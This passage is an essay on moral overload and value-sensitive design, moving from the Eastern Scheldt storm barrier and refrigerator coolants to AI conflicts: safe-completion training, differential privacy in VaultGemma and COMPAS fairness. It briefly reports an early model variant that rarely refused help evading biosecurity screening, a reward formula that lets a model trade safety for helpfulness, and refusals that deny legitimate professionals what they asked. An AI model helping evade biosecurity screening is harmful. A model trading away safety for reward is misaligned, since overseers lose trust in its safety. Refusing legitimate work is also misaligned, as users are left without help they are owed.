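In 1953 a flood broke many of the dikes in the Dutch province of Zeeland and killed more than 1,800 people. The resulting Delta plan included closing off the Eastern Scheldt estuary. From the late 1960s environmentalists objected that the estuary would lose its salt water and tides, and fishermen feared for their industry. The opponents wanted higher dikes instead. In June 1972 students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a third plan, which they had worked out as a study assignment. They suggested a storm surge barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close when a flood threatened, and the Netherlands later built one.

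Van de Poel explains that in value-sensitive design, a "value dam" is a feature that some of the people affected strongly oppose, and a "value flow" is one that most of them want. The students had to work around two value dams, because the environmentalists strongly opposed complete closure and Rijkswaterstaat, the government's water agency, strongly opposed having no dam at all. A barrier that could open and close avoided both.

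Van de Poel calls the barrier a creative compromise. A closed dam would have been safer, and higher dikes would probably have been better for the estuary, so the value conflict remained. But people did not need the best possible result on each value. The barrier ended the moral overload if it was safe enough and left the estuary healthy enough.

Refrigerators are a harder case because the thresholds turned out to be wrong. Manufacturers needed a replacement for the coolant CFC-12 after the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer. CFCs are made by replacing the hydrogen in a simple hydrocarbon with chlorine and fluorine. Leaving more hydrogen in the molecule improves sustainability, because the gas breaks down sooner in the atmosphere, but reduces safety, because the gas ignites more easily.

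In 1987, the engineers Mark McLinden and David Didion defined a region of acceptable coolants. Coolants in this region were non-toxic and non-flammable, in line with industry safety codes, and had at least one hydrogen atom per molecule so that they would not last too long in the atmosphere. Of the candidates that van de Poel compares, only HFC-134a met all three criteria. Its two hydrogen atoms are enough to shorten its life in the atmosphere but too few to make it flammable, and it has no chlorine to damage the ozone layer.

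Environmental groups thought the hydrogen requirement was too lenient, because HFC-134a is a powerful greenhouse gas. Greenpeace persuaded a manufacturer in the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant instead, and the German certification institute TÜV approved the refrigerator as safe. Other European manufacturers followed, using propane and isobutane. They now considered a refrigerator safe if it was very unlikely to explode, even if its coolant could burn.

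Climate law later reflected this objection. From 2015, the European Union's 2014 regulation on fluorinated gases banned new household refrigerators containing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) with a global warming potential of 150 or more. HFC-134a has a potential of 1,430, meaning that a tonne of it warms the climate about as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. Governments agreed to phase down HFCs worldwide in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol.

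| Coolant | Non-flammable | Low explosion risk in the whole refrigerator | At least one hydrogen atom | Warming potential below 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HFC-134a | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isobutane | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the first and third requirements, HFC-134a is the only acceptable coolant in the table. If the climate requirement becomes stricter and the safety requirement stays the same, no coolant in the table passes. Isobutane passes only when the safety requirement changes too.

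People want a non-flammable coolant only so that their refrigerator does not catch fire or explode, and the new requirement protects them from that more directly. The change is therefore not the weakening of a moral code that Hansson warned against, though it could look like it. A council that lowered its privacy threshold from 7 to 3 could not give a similar justification. Asking what a requirement is for is a good way to tell legitimate respecification from an excuse.

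### Checking a supposed solution

Van den Hoven and colleagues claim that an innovation brings moral progress when it is an improvement on every relevant value. Many innovations do not meet this standard. For example, modern farming in many Western countries produces more grain per hectare than before, but less grain per unit of energy.

This standard is reasonable as a guarantee of progress, but it would be too strict as a requirement. If the town has no cameras now, it scores 3 for security and 9 for privacy. The blurring cameras, at 8 and 7, would lower privacy by two points, so they would not count as an improvement on every value. Yet they would give the town its first acceptable plan. Van den Hoven and colleagues also describe moral progress more broadly, as becoming better able to fulfil one's obligations, which fits the cameras and the storm barrier better.

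An engineer can also solve the wrong problem. In the 1960s the physicist Alvin Weinberg wrote about the "technological fix", a technical answer to a social problem. Van den Hoven and colleagues say such fixes are not always bad, but acknowledge that engineers may address only the part of a problem that technology can solve. World hunger, for instance, arguably has less to do with producing too little food than with how food, income and land are distributed. In 2017 van den Hoven took no position on whether technical fixes are genuine solutions to moral problems, saying only that people have an obligation to bring about the change. This leaves a gap, because growing more food does not meet an obligation to end hunger if hungry people cannot afford it.

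The pandemic provided a test of both the hope and the worry. The supposed choice between health and privacy, one of the false dilemmas in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, had a third option in the exposure notification system that Apple and Google built into their phones:

1. Each phone broadcasts random, temporary codes over Bluetooth and records the codes of phones nearby.
2. When someone tests positive, a server publishes that person's codes without learning who they are.
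3. Other phones check the codes against their own records and warn their owners of a possible exposure.

No health authority had to collect a list of who had met whom. But an app that protects privacy resolves the conflict only if it also protects health, and in July 2020 the evidence that tracing apps did so was weak. Nearly 40 percent of Icelanders used a tracing app, with negligible effect, although early findings from Switzerland were more encouraging. Bluetooth measures distance poorly. Apple and Google could also change the system through a software update. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* warns against treating any app as a "silver bullet" that could replace testing and manual tracing. It recommends judging the whole system of technology, institutions and behaviour. For the same reason, the council should ask who will respond when its cameras detect a fight.

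Testing a prototype can reveal some of these problems, but others appear only in use. Van de Poel gives the example of energy-efficient products. They cost less to run, so people may use them more and cancel out the saving. He therefore recommends monitoring a design after its release and changing it if necessary.

### New values and new choices

An innovation may remove one conflict and create another. Nuclear power supplies energy reliably with low greenhouse gas emissions, but leaves radioactive waste that people must store for thousands of years. It meets the thresholds for climate and reliability, but adding a threshold for justice to later generations may rule it out. Van den Hoven and colleagues note that engineers are responding with research on new reactors and fuel cycles, which starts another round of the design cycle.

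Prenatal tests give parents a new choice between continuing a pregnancy and ending it to avoid a child's suffering. Under Kuran's definition, a new option cannot cause moral overload if the values, the thresholds and the scores of the old options stay the same, because any option that was acceptable before is still acceptable. If a test does cause overload, it must therefore change how the old option measures up. Before the test existed, parents who continued a pregnancy were not making a decision about a disease. Once it exists, continuing the pregnancy and refusing the test are both decisions. Designers therefore need to reassess the old options as well as the new one.

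Van den Hoven and colleagues leave open whether developing such tests satisfies Marcus's principle. The answer probably depends on what the diagnosis makes possible. If it allows doctors to treat the baby at birth, parents can respect both life and the wish to prevent suffering, but they cannot if it leaves only a choice between abortion and waiting.

In 2009, Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues raised the deeper objection that people cannot measure moral progress against fixed values if technology changes morality. Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that it does, citing the effect of contraceptives on sexual morals. But they think technology seldom changes fundamental values, so today's values are usually an adequate standard.

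This may be true of fundamental values, but designers mostly work with more specific ones. Van de Poel now lists five kinds of change that matter to them: a new value emerges, an existing value becomes relevant to a technology, its relative importance changes, people understand it differently, or its practical requirements change. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and internet access, changed how people understood privacy. They felt that it intruded on their privacy even when it was not recording, so designers had to consider privacy in shared spaces as well as control over data. HFC-134a shows how much these smaller changes can matter. The coolant once passed every test but later became illegal in new refrigerators, without anyone having to abandon safety or sustainability as values.

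### Would people lose anything by struggling less?

Frank imagines a "moral Shangri-La" in which designers have succeeded, moral conflict is rare, and technology makes it easy to behave well. Street lighting defuses potential fights, shops put sustainable food at eye level, and a drug helps people feel compassion for large numbers of disaster victims. She asks whether moral progress would stall there. Guilt can make people reflect on their habits, and distress can make them act. Inner conflict can also prevent complacency and lead to new ideas, such as nonviolent resistance.

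The worry is a particular problem for the Delft hypothesis that moral residue drives innovation. If innovation removes the residue, it also removes the motive for further innovation.

Frank rejects the worry for two reasons. First, a morally perfect world would not need progress, though she admits that perfection is too much to expect. Her better reason is that people can make progress in other ways. A doctor who spends less effort on routine matters has more attention for a hard decision, such as whether a patient with mild dementia is able to refuse life-saving treatment. People who already act consistently in one area may also notice similar cases they had overlooked. Her example is that recognition of the rights of gay, lesbian and bisexual people in the United States gradually led to more acceptance of transgender people.

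These replies show that progress is possible without struggle, but not that there would be as much progress. Frank also leaves open whether struggle is valuable for other reasons. An Aristotelian might object that virtuous people must know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake, and a Kantian might object that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. These objections apply more to the compassion drug than to most of the Delft examples. A baby phone lets a parent who already cares about both the baby and the neighbours act accordingly, rather than making the parent care about them.

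## Designing AI systems under competing values

### Delft writing on AI

Delft researchers later applied this approach to artificial intelligence. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) starts from four values in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. Designers then work with the people the system will affect, following van de Poel's steps from values to norms to requirements. For example, privacy might require informed consent, which might in turn require a system that collects data only from people who have opted in. Anyone who objects to a requirement can trace it back to the value it serves.

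Aizenberg and van den Hoven expect that sometimes no proposed system will meet every important requirement, a case of moral overload. One response is to innovate, for which they cite van den Hoven and colleagues (2012). The other is to do without AI, just as regulators would refuse to certify an aircraft that failed its safety tests. Aizenberg and van den Hoven warn against assuming that some form of AI is always the solution. Their warning usefully limits the duty to innovate, because an engineer who keeps looking for a better algorithm may never consider leaving the job to a person.

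A third possibility is to divide the job between a person and a machine. A robot could lift a hospital patient out of bed. But when a human carer does the lifting, the carer and patient also get to know each other, which may make the patient more honest about symptoms. Replacing the carer with a robot would lose that relationship, whereas a lifting machine that the carer operates might do the lifting and preserve it.

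Dignum (2017), another Delft author, uses the term "moral overload" in *Responsible Autonomy*. She mentions it only in passing, as one of the problems that AI designers need methods for because they have to build many values into one system. She mostly discusses how a machine might reason through a trolley problem, but one of her proposals is very close to Marcus's principle. Engineers can regulate a machine's environment so that it never faces the dilemma, as on a smart highway where the road infrastructure controls the cars.

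Other work takes the same approach without starting from moral overload. In *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems*, Muhlenbach (2020) draws on Friedman's value-sensitive design and looks for innovations that respect every value at stake. One of his examples is a music service. Recommending only what resembles a listener's favourites is useful to the listener, but lesser-known artists then never find an audience. His team's system recommends music that is moderately different from those favourites, so a fan of trip hop might hear dub but not hard rock. Muhlenbach says this guarantees respect for the conflicting values, though he also describes the system's formula as a compromise between diversity and usefulness. Like the Dutch storm barrier, the system succeeds only if it serves both values well enough.

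The best-known Delft contribution of this kind is the account of "meaningful human control" that Filippo Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. People want machines to act faster or more accurately than a person could, but they also want a person to remain responsible. If control meant that someone had to approve every action, keeping it would often mean giving up the speed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it by two other conditions:

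1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
2. **Tracing.** For anything the system does, there is at least one person in its design or operation who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

A driverless car could meet both conditions, while a car with a driver could fail the second, tracing, if its manufacturer relies on the driver to take over faster than people can react. Tracing is also a good reason to ask who chose the thresholds in any AI system that supposedly resolves a conflict, and whether they can answer for them.

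### Helpfulness and preventing harm

A chatbot should help the people who use it and should not help anyone hurt others. Developers used to handle this conflict by training models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah, et al., 2025) describes how this approach went wrong with OpenAI's o3 model, which was given two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework charge from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and flatly refused the blunter one.

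Requests like these are "dual-use", meaning that the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. With only two options, the developer faces something like the town council's problem before the blurring cameras: a full answer may be unsafe, and a refusal is useless to a professional who is planning a display. OpenAI's "safe-completions" add a third option, which is to give the part of the answer that is safe. The training has two stages:

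1. The model learns from examples to answer directly, to give only general guidance, or to decline with an explanation and some alternatives.
2. Other models then grade its answers for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, each between 0 and 1. The reward is *h* × *s*.

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation, because an answer with *s* = 0 gets no reward. But the formula sets no minimum safety score above zero. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety gets a reward of 0.54, while a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets only 0.5. The model can therefore still increase its reward during training by trading a little safety for more helpfulness, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the safety policy.

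OpenAI also changed the policy. The test for illegal behaviour used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It is now whether the answer would "meaningfully facilitate" harm by making it materially easier to carry out, so the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work. It must still refuse anyone who states a harmful intention. Like the refrigerator makers' revised safety requirement, the new rule is closer to the old one's purpose. The change could also be a convenient way for a company to relax its own rules, so it matters whether the answers became less safe.

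Safe-completion training appears to have made the model more helpful without making it less safe. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method, then had outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compare their answers to requests about illegal behaviour. The reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. Unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful under the newer method. On a set of biology prompts, graders put 14.7 percent of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completions, in the moderate or high harm categories, compared with 42.7 percent for o3, which was trained with refusals. But those two models differ in many other ways,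 so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how OpenAI defines it. On its four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1, while a refusal that offers concrete alternatives can score 3. That is reasonable, since alternatives do help. But the method reduced the conflict without removing it. In the firework example, GPT-5 withholds the numbers and suggests asking the manufacturer, so the professional still lacks what they asked for.

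OpenAI has kept this approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure on difficult requests. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and does better on legitimate ones. These average results meet van den Hoven and colleagues' demanding standard of improvement on every relevant value, at least for safety and helpfulness.

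However, averages can hide inconsistent behaviour. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that varies the user's apparent intent while keeping the task the same, found models that looked safe overall but changed their behaviour after a minor rewording. The two firework requests exposed the same fault in o3. A safeguard can also disappear between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested without its external filters, that rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters were compensating for a gap in the model's own training.

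OpenAI sets the thresholds and makes them stricter for users it believes are under 18. Astra can also refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high risk. This lets most people get fuller answers, but Astra may refuse to help a legitimate researcher whom OpenAI has flagged by mistake.

### Privacy and capability

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including personal information. Engineers can limit this with differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any one item of data can affect the result. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single item, and let *M* be the training procedure. For every set *S* of models that training might produce, the guarantee is:

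P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Since e² is about 7.4, including a particular item in the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ.

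At each step, the training procedure caps the influence of every item and adds random noise. The team used batches of roughly 518,000 items so that the noise would matter less. They tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation in about a million samples, but they did detect some in every earlier and later Gemma model they tested that was trained without differential privacy.

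This makes the model less capable. The first three rows below come from Sinha and colleagues. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), who had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the percentage of claims that the real articles supported.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, similar size, no guarantee | GPT-2, from 2019 |
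|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Accuracy of articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Accuracy of articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate the loss at about five years of progress. Not all of the gap to Gemma 3 is due to privacy, because the two models had different training data. But Ramesh and colleagues trained an older model, GPT-J, on the same new articles with and without differential privacy. The model's accuracy on the AI articles was 37.7 percent without differential privacy and 31.6 percent with it at ε = 8, about the same as before it was trained on the articles.

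Part of this conflict is logical, because the guarantee itself prevents a fact that occurs in only one item from having much effect on the model, whether the fact is a patient's diagnosis or the melting point of an obscure compound. No better algorithm will change this at the same ε. The guarantee does allow a model to learn facts that occur often, so failures to learn those are a technical problem. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The experiment was small, and VaultGemma answers some trivia at ε = 2, so larger training runs evidently do better.

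Engineers could apply differential privacy only when they later train an existing model on sensitive records. Ramesh and colleagues found that this did not noticeably damage what the model had already learned. But this approach protects only the later records, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security about its earlier training data. A system that looks up public facts when it answers, instead of memorising them, might be a better way to enlarge the opportunity set.

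VaultGemma has reduced the conflict by giving developers a model with a real privacy guarantee. Moral overload remains in medicine, where Ramesh and colleagues consider both privacy and factual accuracy non-negotiable. VaultGemma gets more than half its claims wrong, so it fails the accuracy requirement. Gemma 3 very nearly fails it too, which leaves developers with a poor choice between the two.

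Google's researchers chose the privacy threshold and what counts as one item, which they set at a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Someone whose details appear in many sequences therefore has weaker protection than an ε of 2 suggests. Some documents also appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. By the standard rule for groups of items, seven copies raise ε to 14. The factor of 7.4 then becomes about 1.2 million, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

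### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such tool, COMPAS, wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that the labels were about equally reliable for both groups. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why both could be right. Her result uses four quantities:

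- **Base rate (*p*):** the share of a group who will reoffend.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of people the tool flags who do reoffend.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of reoffenders the tool misses.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

They are related by an identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

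Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (80 percent) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone the tool flags, if 80 percent of them reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People it flags wrongly | 100 | 40 |
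| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

People in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the other group. The designer could lower group A's false alarm rate to 0.05 by flagging fewer people, but if the PPV stays at 0.8, the tool would then miss 80 percent of group A's reoffenders instead of 20 percent. As long as the base rates differ and the tool catches some reoffenders but also flags some people wrongly, no design can equalise the PPV, the false alarm rate and the miss rate across the groups.

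Better prediction reduces the disparity but doesn't remove it. If the PPV rises to 0.9 and the FNR falls to 0.1, the false positive rates become 0.10 and 0.025. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7.5, but people in group A still face four times the risk of a false positive. This ratio depends only on the base rates, so it stays the same unless false positives are eliminated.

This conflict differs from the foxhunter's because all three measures could be equal if base rates were equal or there were no false alarms. A software designer cannot simply bring about either condition. Rejecting AI does not remove the problem either, because the identity is arithmetic and applies equally to a judge who sorts defendants by intuition, though the judge's errors are harder to count.

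However, exact equality may be the wrong requirement. A legislature might allow false positive rates to differ by up to 10 points. The better tool would meet that threshold and the first would not, so innovation could end the overload without contradicting the impossibility result. Whether a 10-point gap is acceptable is a moral question, and people in group A may reasonably say it is not.

Designers and courts can also change what a flag does. If it keeps someone in jail before trial, a false alarm is a serious injustice. If it leads to help with transport to court or finding work, a false alarm is much less serious for the person, and the same unequal rates do less harm. The prediction itself is also open to question, because the tool learns from correlations in records of past arrests and its prediction about someone may rest on what similar people have done. Aizenberg and van den Hoven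 want designers to question such predictions and to give the people affected a justification they can understand and contest.

Designers still cannot achieve equality on all the fairness measures at once, and can ease the conflict only by changing the thresholds or the consequences of being flagged. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe and ProPublica's journalists chose different standards of fairness, and the defendants, who had the most to lose from either choice, did not set either one.
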